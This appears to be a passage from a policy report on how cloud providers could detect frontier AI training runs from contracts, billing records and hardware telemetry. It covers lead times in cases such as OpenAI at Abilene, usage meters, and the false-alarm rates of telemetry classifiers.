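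A contract's value and length together are more informative than its value alone. Mayer Brown contrasts a contract that has 18 months and $50 million left with one that has five years and $2 billion left. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 per H100-hour, the smaller contract buys about 21 million hours, or 1,600 H100s running continuously, which is about half the threshold for a closer look. The larger buys about 850 million hours, or 19,400 H100s running continuously. Nine months on those chips would be considerably more than enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

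The law firm mainly discusses what happens when someone buys the customer, which also matters for KYC. Many of these contracts treat a change of control as a transfer that needs the provider's consent. A provider with such a clause has the right to be asked when the company behind a large reservation changes hands. Without the clause, it might check the original owners carefully and never hear about the new ones.

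Prepayment is the firmest evidence of a sale before the machines arrive. Microsoft's $9.7 billion contract with IREN, a data-centre company, included a 20% prepayment, or about $1.9 billion, according to The Rush News' *Microsoft inks $9.7B AI cloud deal with IREN*. The 20% figure deserves some caution because The Rush News is an aggregator, and Windows Central's *Another billion‑dollar bet* supports only the size of the deal. Smaller customers often pay the full price upfront, as Together AI requires for reservations.

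In IREN's sale to Microsoft, the buyer is itself a cloud provider. Windows Central says that Microsoft needs the chips for its Copilot assistants, for Azure's AI services and for developing OpenAI's models. IREN's records would contain Microsoft's name and a number of GPUs, but might not mention OpenAI.

### After signature

A large order usually arrives in batches. IREN was due to install Microsoft's chips in phases through 2026, and The Rush News reports that the contract depended on IREN meeting milestones. The delivery schedule includes sites and dates that the headline figures omit, and it is one of the few records that can show whether the chips will be in one place or several.

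The customer will normally want to test a batch of accelerators before accepting it. The test would measure how many accelerators work and how fast they exchange data, so the provider's engineers learn before a run starts whether the cluster could support frontier training. The test can't distinguish training from other work that needs accelerators to exchange data quickly, and a customer who plans only inference may ask for a good network anyway.

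If a customer pays for a fixed block of capacity, the invoices stay the same from month to month whether the machines are training a model or sitting idle. Bills for Azure's capacity reservations are more informative because Microsoft lists used and unused machines separately. In its example, a customer who reserves ten machines and starts six gets a bill for six machines and four unused reservations. A jump from mostly unused to fully used would be a good time to look at telemetry, although the bill doesn't identify what the machines are doing.

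Customers often need more capacity than they first ordered, and how the addition is recorded depends on the provider. Google doesn't let customers modify an approved reservation, so extra capacity needs a new request. Lambda doesn't extend its clusters. In a large negotiated deal, the addition may be a short order form under a master agreement signed years before. A reviewer who sees only new customers, or only orders above a certain size, could miss a frontier-scale expansion made through a series of modest orders.

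The extreme case is an umbrella contract, which gives the customer a large pool of capacity for several years and lets it start new runs without another deal. Together AI sells a small version, in which a project can hold a pool of capacity and draw from it for scheduled periods, each with its own booking. With a dedicated cluster, the customer would more likely schedule its own jobs, and the provider might receive no new commercial record when a run begins.

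### Long commitments and short ones

In 2026, Amazon, Together AI and Lambda all sell capacity for terms of a few months or less, but customers who want a lot of new chips increasingly have to commit for years and pay part of the price upfront.

In an interview reported in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026), Aran Khanna said that access to Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, requires a two-year commitment with 25% to 30% paid upfront. Khanna has an obvious interest in making commitments sound alarming, because his company, Archera, insures customers against cloud commitments they turn out not to need. His claim isn't true of every provider, since Amazon lists the B300 among its Capacity Blocks, which require no multi-year commitment. It may well be true of orders for more chips than Amazon's limit allows.

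Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that many of the GPUs the company was buying were already under contract to customers for most of the chips' useful life, according to Computer Weekly. Providers like these contracts because they don't want to own expensive hardware that nobody wants to rent in two years.

A long contract term can make the purchase that signals a training run much larger than the run requires. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 14,700 Blackwell chips for 90 days and costs $130 million to $160 million. If the provider insists on two years, the developer has to buy 258 million accelerator-hours for $1.0 billion to $1.3 billion. The upfront payment alone would be roughly $260 million to $390 million, about twice the price of the run.

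The contract would then cover eight runs of that size, or one run and 21 months of other work. A two-year term reflects how the provider pays for its chips and is very weak evidence of how long the developer plans to train. Contracts of three to six months are closer to the length of an actual run and probably better evidence of one, but they are also the easiest for developers to buy in pieces through a website.

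### Lenders, landlords and chip makers

Several other companies may see parts of the deal. A provider that borrows to buy chips will often have to show the lender its customer contract, because the customer's payments repay the loan. The lender would learn the customer's name, the length of the contract and the minimum payments. It would have good reason to read these terms carefully, but would care much less about whether the customer planned to train a model.

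An insurer may know how much of a commitment the customer used, which the lender doesn't. Archera has to find this out because it pays customers for the part they leave unused. Mayer Brown advises companies buying AI developers to map the target's computing by provider, workload, accelerator type, site, committed capacity and renewal date. Such a map would cover every provider, which no single provider's records can do. However, it exists only when someone is buying the company, and confidentiality agreements would normally keep it private.

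Landlords may hear about a new site early, because someone has to arrange the electricity, but they often don't know which developer will use it.

Chip makers can see more of the market. Nvidia supplies most of the cloud providers in this section and knows how many accelerators each has ordered, but it doesn't automatically learn who will rent them. In 2026, it reportedly tried to find out who the renters would be and to influence who they were.

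That July, Nvidia introduced its AI Compute Partnership, under which it commits to rent capacity in newly built AI data centres and guarantees them a minimum revenue. The headline figure for its commitments is $36 billion. In August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia had told some cloud providers in the programme that they could lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. Some partners resented this attempt to influence their business, according to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The *Journal* also reported that Nvidia had paused some deals, partly because of internal worries about antitrust scrutiny.

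Nvidia denied the pause. A spokesperson said the business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand", but this statement did not address the demand to approve customers.

If Nvidia did review its partners' customers, it could notice one developer renting from several partners at the same time, which the partners can't see themselves. This would help with detecting split orders. But the reported purpose was commercial, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, so it has its own reasons to favour some customers over others. The cloud providers' reaction also suggests that they would resist handing over customer lists voluntarily, even to a supplier that guarantees part of their revenue.

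## How early a contract reveals a run

A provider's sales records exist before a training run starts, and their value as an early sign depends on their lead time, which is the time between a signal becoming available and the run starting. For example, a contract signed in January for a run that starts in June has a lead time of five months. In the public cases with usable dates, the first machines arrived anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year after the agreement.

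### The dates on which someone could notice a run

The table uses the earlier example of 37,000 H100s running steadily for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. Training starts on day 0.

| Event | Evidence that first exists then | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Sales staff's notes of a rough request | Some time before signing |
| Signing | Binding quantity, term and delivery dates, and so a compute budget | Weeks to well over a year before day 0 |
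| Delivery | Installed machines and acceptance test results | Days to months before day 0 |
| Start of training | Telemetry of sustained power draw and heavy traffic between nodes | Day 0 |
| Use passes 10^25 operations | A usage meter above that level | Day 9 |
| Use passes 10^26 operations | A usage meter above the 2023 US reporting threshold | Day 90 |
| Completion | Telemetry of the cluster going quiet or switching to other work | Day 90 |
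| Release | A public model, sometimes with the developer's account of the hardware | Weeks to months after completion |

The date of the inquiry is the hardest to establish, because companies announce deals but not the talks that led to them. It is safest to measure lead time from the signing and treat any earlier hint as extra warning.

A model's release is easy to date but can come months after training ends. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. OpenAI launched it the following March, after what he calls a six-month delay. The gap was much shorter for GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in late March 2026 that pre-training was over, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a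 "very strong" model internally*. The model came out on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Axios also reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

### OpenAI and Oracle at Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is the case with the most public dates. Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. On 11 June 2024, Oracle (2024) reported that it had signed more than 30 AI contracts from March to May, worth over $12.5 billion in total. One was with OpenAI "to train ChatGPT in the Oracle Cloud".

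Oracle did not name a site, so the link to Abilene is an inference, though a fairly good one. Construction began in June 2024, according to Crusoe (2025), and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to 31 May. Raffetto (2025), in *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*, says the original plan was for Oracle to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. That matches Oracle's announcement, in which chairman Larry Ellison described an agreement with Microsoft to support OpenAI. The contract might also have covered chips elsewhere in Oracle's cloud.

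By October 2024, Crusoe had a long-term lease with a tenant it described only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". The tenant planned to start moving in equipment in the first half of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and in July OpenAI said it had recently begun early training and inference on them. Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully operational around 26 September, with 127,000 H100 equivalents, and the second around 24 December, which doubled the total.

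*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, but does not give a start date or specify whether the site handled pre-training, reinforcement learning or both. If OpenAI pre-trained the model there for three to six months and finished in late March 2026, it started between late September and late December 2025. The contract's lead time would then be 16 to 19 months if Oracle signed on the last day of the quarter, and up to 22 months if it signed on the first. If the site handled only reinforcement learning, OpenAI probably started later, which would make the lead time longer.

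GPT-5.5 may not have been the first model trained at Abilene. According to Nvidia, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, entirely on GB200 systems. Abilene has these systems, but Nvidia does not identify the training site. The lead time for the first model trained at Abilene could therefore be somewhat shorter than the estimate for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI pre-trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Aidan Clark of OpenAI, whom Siegler quotes. Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 GPUs, so the run needed at least two full buildings, which were not ready until about 24 December 2025. A run of about 119 days, the length estimated earlier, must have started by early May 2026 to finish before the release on 3 September. The lead time from the end of May 2024 to the start of the run was therefore about 19 to 23 months.

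### Project Rainier and Colossus 1

In November 2024, Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud and training partner and announced a further $4 billion investment from Amazon. On 3 December, Amazon unveiled Project Rainier, a cluster it was building with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Amazon announces new ‘Rainier’ AI compute cluster with Anthropic*. The cluster came online in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land. That is 7 to 10 months after the partnership announcement. The two companies may have signed the capacity contract earlier, which would make the interval longer.

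Amazon later described the Project Rainier cluster as fully operational, with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips and more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its previous models. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) dates that announcement to 29 October. Amazon said Anthropic was using the cluster to build and deploy Claude but did not name a model, so the time from contract to training run can't be determined from the announcement.

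Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that SpaceX took over with xAI, moved much faster. The companies announced it on 6 May 2026. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that SpaceX was to supply the site's entire capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month. SpaceX's stock market listing filing, quoted by Willison (2026), gives a slightly slower schedule, with capacity ramping up in May and June at a reduced fee. The filing also covers capacity at Colossus 2 and puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

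Inquiries for this deal probably began late as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, so it could hardly have known long in advance that it would need so much extra capacity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to raise the usage limits on its products, which suggests the capacity was for inference. No company statement ties a model to the site, so there may be no large training run to measure.

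| Case | Agreement | First capacity | First model publicly tied to it | Agreement to first capacity | Agreement to start of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene | March–May 2024 | June 2025 | GPT-5.5, released 23 April 2026 | 12–16 months | About 16–22 months, estimated |
| Anthropic and Amazon, Rainier | Announced November 2024 | July–September 2025 | Not public | 7–10 months | Open |
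| Anthropic and SpaceX, Colossus 1 | May 2026 | May 2026 | Not public | Under 1 month | Open |
| Anthropic and Amazon, expansion | Announced April 2026 | Planned within 3 months | Not public | Up to 3 months | Open |

These cases differ mainly in how much of the data centre already existed. Abilene was bare land when Oracle signed, while Colossus 1 was already running. Anthropic's spring 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom falls between the two, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that its capacity will start to arrive in 2027, at least eight months after the deal. A provider can therefore estimate most of a contract's lead time by checking whether the machines are already in place.

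The sample is only three or four cases, all involving two of the largest developers. The dates also come from companies that prefer to announce good news. A smaller developer reserving 37,000 accelerators would more likely get them from a provider's existing or nearly finished sites, so its contract would probably give less warning than Abilene did.

### What telemetry and a usage meter would show

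Telemetry and usage meters provide data only once the machines are running. In the example, the provider could notice the change in power draw and traffic within minutes of the start, but the developer's tests of the cluster might look the same for a while. A steady pattern over a day or so would be stronger evidence, and by then the run would have performed about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or 1% of the total.

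A usage meter takes longer to reveal a run because the operations have to add up first. At a steady pace, the example run reaches 10^25 operations on day 9 and 10^26 on day 90, when it ends. Egan and Heim's proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of the 10^26 threshold would arrive on days 45 and 72. Those warnings leave time to ask questions, but most of the money is already spent by the second one.

The meter works better for bigger runs. The table compares the example with a run on the scale of Astra, using the hardware and efficiency assumed earlier for the larger run.

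| Operations so far | Example run (10^26 in total) | Astra-scale run (9 × 10^26 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Day 9 | Day 1 |
| 5 × 10^25 (50% warning) | Day 45 | Day 7 |
| 8 × 10^25 (80% warning) | Day 72 | Day 11 |
| 10^26 | Day 90 | Day 13 |
| End of run | Day 90 | Day 119 |

In an Astra-scale run, metered compute passes the threshold with almost 90% of the training still to do. A regulator who cares only about the very largest runs therefore loses less by relying on a meter than one who wants to catch every run above 10^26.

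The meter has a different problem with the biggest customers, because it counts all of their work. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which could perform 10^26 operations in about two days at 35% of peak. Its total use would pass a threshold of that size within days, whether or not it was training anything. For the count to be useful, the provider would need telemetry showing which machines were working on which job.

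The contract at Abilene came 16 months or more before the first signal telemetry could have given of GPT-5.5. At Colossus 1, the contract would have preceded the first telemetry signal by at most a few weeks if Anthropic had started a run as soon as the machines became available. A provider could still use those weeks to check the customer and ask about its plans, but it would have to do so quickly. The 220,000 GPUs could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 15 days, assuming they perform like H100s at 35% of peak.

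### When the advantage shrinks

Contracts for installed machines give the least warning, because the customer can start almost immediately. Such contracts may become more common. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, explains that providers rarely move a rack once it is installed, because a hall with power, cooling and networking is scarcer than the chips. Credit agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also bar those companies from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. When one customer's contract ends, the provider therefore offers the same cluster to another.

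Many of those clusters will be several years old by then, and a frontier developer would usually prefer newer chips. Contracts with early exits are the exception. Either side can end the agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and doing so would put a very large cluster back on the market.

Developers can also pay for speed. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026), CoreWeave reported a price of about $40 million per megawatt per year for contracts of three to six months signed in the third quarter of 2026. Contracts of five years or more cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. As Cape Fear Advisors points out, part of the gap comes from differences in chips, signing dates and customers' credit, so the gap overstates the premium for a short contract.

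At $40 million, the example run on Blackwell chips would cost about $300 million, roughly twice the earlier estimate. This assumes about 2 kilowatts per GPU, as in Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, and that CoreWeave measures power the same way. Such a contract would give the provider little warning, perhaps days, but a customer who pays double for three months of a large cluster probably has a specific use for it.

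An expansion of an existing deal can also deliver capacity quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It expected "meaningful compute in the next three months" and nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year. Amazon already knew the customer, so its staff had less reason to ask new questions, and later runs covered by the same contract may not prompt any.

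Sometimes a developer finds the capacity for a run without buying any. OpenAI decided to shut down its video app, Sora, to free computing power for Spud and other priorities, according to The Decoder. A provider's sales staff would have seen no new order, and the first sign might have been telemetry showing that a cluster had switched from serving videos to training. A developer with more than a million accelerators could supply the example run several times over by reassigning a tenth of them.

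Late delivery makes the dates in a contract unreliable, even though it lengthens the time between signing and training. In March 2025, Crusoe expected to complete the second phase at Abilene, buildings 3 to 8, by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that buildings 3 and 4 were operational in May, buildings 5 and 6 by 10 September and the last two around 1 November. A provider that planned to check telemetry on the promised date would have found four of the buildings still unfinished, and the customer might meanwhile have moved its run to another provider.

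Waiting for the whole cluster is the opposite mistake. At Abilene, OpenAI was running early training jobs within weeks of the first racks arriving, about three months before the first building was fully operational. The date to watch is therefore the date of the first delivery that could support a run of the relevant size. In the Blackwell version of the example, that delivery is about 14,700 chips, less than a third of the number in one Abilene building.

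### The cost of being early

When Oracle signed with OpenAI in spring 2024, the model that OpenAI would train on that capacity in 2026 was probably only a rough plan. Frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, or about 13-fold over 19 months. Training Astra took about 43 times as many operations as training GPT-4, the largest OpenAI model with a public estimate when Oracle signed.

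Better training methods have the opposite effect. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls to less than a fifth in 19 months. A provider that predicted the eventual model's abilities from its 2024 contract would probably have underestimated them, even if it had worked out the compute budget correctly.

The compute budget may be uncertain if the chips are not yet on sale. In 2026, Amazon said that customers had reserved a significant part of its Trainium4 chips about 18 months before they would be broadly available. Amazon presumably has a target for the chip's speed, but nobody can yet measure what share of it a training run will achieve. A provider could record a range at signing and replace it with a measured figure after the acceptance tests.

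The purpose of the contracted capacity is often equally unclear. Oracle's mention of training ChatGPT was unusually specific, but it named a product that OpenAI has since rebuilt on several models. Anthropic's 2026 agreement with Amazon covers both training and running Claude, with no public breakdown between the two. Anthropic may not know the breakdown either, since it depends on how many people use Claude over the next ten years.

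The customer for planned capacity can also change. OpenAI and Oracle originally planned to expand the Abilene site, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest in the extra capacity, but Microsoft ended up with it. Epoch AI expects the expansion to reach almost 1.5 million H100 equivalents in late 2027. Anyone who had recorded it as an early sign of an OpenAI run would have been wrong about both the company and the date.

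A false alarm of this kind does little harm if the provider only notes the order and checks again later. It does more harm if a regulator acts on it, for instance by asking a developer to describe a model it hasn't designed. The developer could truthfully answer that it doesn't know, and the regulator would have learned almost nothing.

First delivery is probably a better time than signing to ask detailed questions. At Abilene, the first racks arrived about three to six months before OpenAI probably started pre-training GPT-5.5, if it did so there. By then, the site, the chips and the user were settled, and OpenAI presumably knew much more about the model it would train. In a deal like Colossus 1, signing and delivery happen at almost the same time, so the provider has to ask before it hands over the machines.

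## Whether contracts are more reliable than technical monitoring

A provider that uses contracts to look for frontier training runs will miss few runs on rented chips, because a developer has to buy a great deal of capacity before it can train a frontier model. It will also raise many false alarms, because most large orders are for other work. The best telemetry classifier makes few errors of either kind in small tests, but a provider that ran it on every customer would still get far more false alarms than true ones.

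Missed runs and false alarms also hurt different people. If a run is missed, a regulator doesn't know that a powerful model exists. A false alarm forces an innocent customer to explain itself to a government, and the provider may lose that customer.

### What a customer can falsify

Heim and colleagues sorted the data that providers hold by how easily a customer could falsify each kind. Their ratings are expert judgements based on privacy policies and conversations with providers, and nobody tested them by trying to falsify the data.

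| Data | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, billing address and IP address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data, such as hardware requested and hours used | Yes | "Highly difficult or impossible" |
| Cluster data, such as power draw and traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by changing the workload, which probably slows it down |
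| Node data, such as how busy each accelerator is | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
| Code and training data | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

Billing data are the most reliable because the provider supplies the machines and counts them itself. A customer who wants 37,000 accelerators has to order and pay for that many, whatever it says about them. Information about the customer's identity is much less reliable. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks' checks on risky customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Doing this for every cloud customer would be impractical, but providers could afford it for the few that can rent a frontier-sized cluster.

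The hardware reserved in a contract also limits how much computation a run can perform. The example reservation of 37,000 H100s for 90 days could perform at most 2.9 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit work, even if every chip ran at full speed throughout. A real run would reach about a third of that. A provider can therefore rule out frontier training runs by most of its customers with near certainty, unless they are combining its machines with someone else's.

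The provider still has to choose a suitable threshold for flagging orders. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. The formula used earlier gives about 38,000 at the same percentage, so their figure implies a chip more than a third slower. A provider that looked only at orders above 60,000 would miss the example run. Someone who mainly fears missed runs should set the threshold well below the central estimate and accept more false alarms.

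### What the capacity is for

Most false alarms from contracts come from customers who could train a frontier model with their capacity but use it for something else. The table shows how several developers split their computing between research and development (R&D) and serving users. The last column shows serving as a share of the two combined.

| Developer and period | R&D | Serving users | Serving share |
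|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third of it | Under 33% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, which used the companies' own listing documents for MiniMax and Z.ai but press reports for Anthropic. It calculated the $2.7 billion from a reported profit margin, treating Anthropic's entire cost of revenue as computing. The 2026 row is more reliable because it comes from Anthropic's own stock market filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) summarises that filing.

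Growing demand for AI products should make a large order weaker evidence of training, since more of the capacity goes to users. This seems to have happened at OpenAI, where R&D took a smaller share of capacity in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so developers have good reason to buy capacity to keep up with their users. Anthropic, for example, said it aimed to use Colossus 1 to raise its usage limits.

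The serving share of Anthropic's overall computing seems to have fallen even though its revenue reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about $4.5 billion in all of 2025. Some of the fall may be due to a difference in accounting, but the filing is still good evidence against the idea that a big developer's contracts are now mostly for serving.

R&D includes much more than final training runs, though. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of R&D computing at three other developers. If that range also holds for Anthropic, and R&D took about two thirds of its computing bill, its final runs cost roughly $570 million to $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That would pay for several runs of 10^26 operations. But Anthropic spread its computing over at least four providers, and some of them may have hosted none of its final runs.

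The table also suggests that a provider should consider how many users a customer has. Z.ai spent only about 5% of its compute on serving in early 2025. A large order from a developer like that is much better evidence of research or training than the same order from OpenAI.

Many large customers aren't frontier developers, so a provider that treated every big order as a sign of a frontier run would often flag companies that have no frontier model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%. It expects the top developers' share to rise, which would gradually reduce these false alarms.

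### What contract length and stated purpose reveal

A contract's length helps distinguish capacity rented for a single training run from capacity rented for other uses. A frontier run typically takes about 100 days, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). A contract of three to six months is therefore long enough for about one or two runs, while a five-year contract is long enough for about 18.

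For each contract length, the next table shows the smallest order of H100s that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, assuming that the developer wants to finish within nine months and the chips run at 35% of peak speed.

| Contract length | H100s needed | Accelerator-hours bought | Share that the run uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 37,000 | 79 million | 100% |
| 180 days | 18,400 | 79 million | 100% |
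| Nine months | 12,200 | 79 million | 100% |
| Two years | 12,200 | 215 million | 37% |
| Five years | 12,200 | 536 million | 15% |

A customer who buys the 90-day contract and doesn't do a large run has paid for a lot of chips with little time to use them on anything else. A customer with the five-year contract will use at least 85% of the contracted hours for other work even if it does the run. The provider can also estimate the date of the run from the short contract, for which the customer usually pays a premium. Someone who expects a temporary surge of users might want a short contract too, so it isn't conclusive evidence of a training run.

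Long contracts make the total number of hours misleading. A five-year order for 79 million hours, the same total as in the example, is only about 1,800 H100s. In nine months they could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, far too few for a 10^26 run. A provider should therefore calculate the compute budget over the nine months when the customer has the most capacity, rather than over the whole term. Otherwise it will flag small customers with long contracts.

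Anthropic's commitments show that the largest contracts are no longer tied to a single training run. The company has promised to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Deals starting in 2026 and 2027 account for $417 billion of this and last from one to 20 years. Anthropic cannot know what it will train in 2040, so the end date of a 20-year deal does not help predict a run.

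A customer may also end a long contract early. At the monthly price in the SpaceX filing that Willison quotes, Anthropic's deal is worth roughly $45 billion, but the 90-day exit clause means that only about $3.75 billion is committed. Ninety days on the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would still be enough for about six runs of 10^26 operations, if the chips perform like H100s. Early termination would therefore greatly reduce the number of large runs Anthropic could do there, but would have little effect on whether it could do one at all.

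Capacity that is never delivered, like OpenAI's planned expansion at Abilene, is a clearer source of false alarms. The provider can correct for this by counting only machines it has delivered or that have a firm delivery date within the period it cares about.

Companies sometimes state what the capacity is for, as Oracle did when it said that OpenAI would train ChatGPT on its cloud. A customer who admits to planning a frontier run has little to gain by lying, especially if the admission means more paperwork. A customer who says it only wants to serve users might be telling the truth, but a customer avoiding oversight would say the same. Customers can also change their plans, as OpenAI did when it moved computing from its video app to training without needing anyone's permission. The amount of capacity and the length of the contract are better evidence because the customer pays for both.

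### What telemetry can detect

The early case for telemetry rested on fairly thin evidence. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The interviewees said providers often already collect measurements from clusters and nodes to understand customers' workloads and improve the service. This is useful evidence that the data exist, but much weaker evidence that providers could use them to find a frontier run, since the companies were collecting them for a different purpose.

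They relied mainly on research at MIT for evidence that a computer can identify workloads from such data. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 jobs that the researchers ran and labelled themselves. The jobs trained ten types of model, such as image classifiers and small language models, in 26 variants. The researchers then used a classifier to identify the variant from about a minute of GPU readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The best early version was right 93% of the time. Accuracy was at most 83% when the minute came from the start of a job, perhaps because every model loads its data in much the same way. Later that year, *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) raised the best result above 95%.

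The 95% figure is easy to overinterpret because every job in the labelled set was a training job, so the classifier never had to distinguish training from serving users. The jobs were also tiny, with about five GPU recordings each (over 17,000 recordings for 3,430 jobs), and each machine held only two V100 chips. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers' jobs were probably more uniform than real customers' work, and that a cloud has a wider variety of hardware. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for a provider that has to report its customers to a regulator.

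*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether monitoring can detect that a chip is training a model. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia GPU models, up to the Blackwell generation. The jobs included training, inference, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, the researchers recorded nine basic readings that any recent Nvidia GPU provides, without looking at the customer's code or data. Their classifier labelled 98.2% of short samples correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

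This is a big improvement on the MIT work, and it greatly weakens the old objection that telemetry can't distinguish training from other heavy computing. The classifier had more trouble with training jobs that Rahman and Tajdari disguised, but it still caught nearly all of those that used several GPUs.

Scale remains a problem, because the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs and all the jobs together took about 117 GPU-hours, compared with 79 million for the example run. A larger run may be easier to detect because its chips have to exchange so much data, but that is a prediction. The result also holds only if nobody has tampered with the readings. That is a reasonable assumption for a customer who rents machines and doesn't control their operating system, but a company that runs its own data centre could forge the readings unless the chips had special protection.

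Even a perfect version of this classifier would raise false alarms about frontier runs, because it detects training without determining its size. Its examples of training jobs included a 2019 language model and an image classifier that runs on a single GPU, and thousands of cloud customers do similar work every day. The provider has to get the size of a run from the contract or a usage meter.

Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classifiers work only while the two leave different traces, which may become less true as their designs converge. Rahman and Tajdari are more optimistic. Training has to work backwards through the model to adjust its numbers, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. They calculate that training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference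 on the same amount of text, a difference that disguising the workload cannot remove.

Reinforcement learning is a difficult case for this argument because much of it is inference, and the chips doing that inference could look exactly like chips serving users. If this stage of training keeps growing, a telemetry check could identify the chips that update the model but miss most of the computing used to train it.

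### Why the order of checks matters

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, 20 of whom are training frontier models, and a telemetry test that correctly classifies 95% of each group. These numbers are invented, but they show how an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms.

If the provider tests every customer, it flags 19 of the 20 frontier developers. It also flags 5% of the other 9,980 customers, which is 499 false alarms. Only 19 of its 518 alarms, or about 4%, are right. The test is as accurate as before, but frontier developers are so rare that even a small error rate among the other customers produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

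If 100 customers have large contracts, including all 20 frontier developers, and the provider tests only those 100, it still flags 19 developers but raises only 4 false alarms. About 83% of its alarms are then correct. The table shows two other cases.

| Check | Runs found | Runs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry on all 10,000 customers | 19 | 1 | 499 | 4% |
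| Large contract only | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20% |
| Large contract, then telemetry | 19 | 1 | 4 | 83% |
| The same, if 4 of the 20 developers have no large contract | 15 | 5 | 4 | 78% |

The last row shows the drawback of checking contracts first. If the contract check misses a developer, the provider never runs the telemetry test on it, however good that test is. The developer might have split its order across several providers, or it might own its chips and never sign a contract. If catching every run matters more than avoiding false alarms, the provider should also run a lightweight telemetry check on customers the contract check didn't flag, at least those with a few thousand chips.

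The example also makes the generous assumption that the test is as accurate for the 100 large customers as for the rest, at 95%. Companies that rent many closely linked chips are more likely than others to do work that resembles frontier training. If the test were wrong about 20% of the 80 large customers not doing frontier training, it would raise 16 false alarms, and about 54% of its alarms would be right, which is much lower than 83% but still much higher than 4%.

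At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, a provider would get about 305 false alarms from testing all 10,000 customers and two or three from testing only the selected 100. Improving the test from 95% to about 98% therefore helps much less than choosing whom to test. In practice it would help even less, because their classifier detects any kind of training and the provider cares only about very large runs.

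Repeating the test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A provider could take a reading every minute for a week and flag only customers whose usage looks like training most of the time. This would remove random errors, but it would still flag customers whose ordinary work resembles training.

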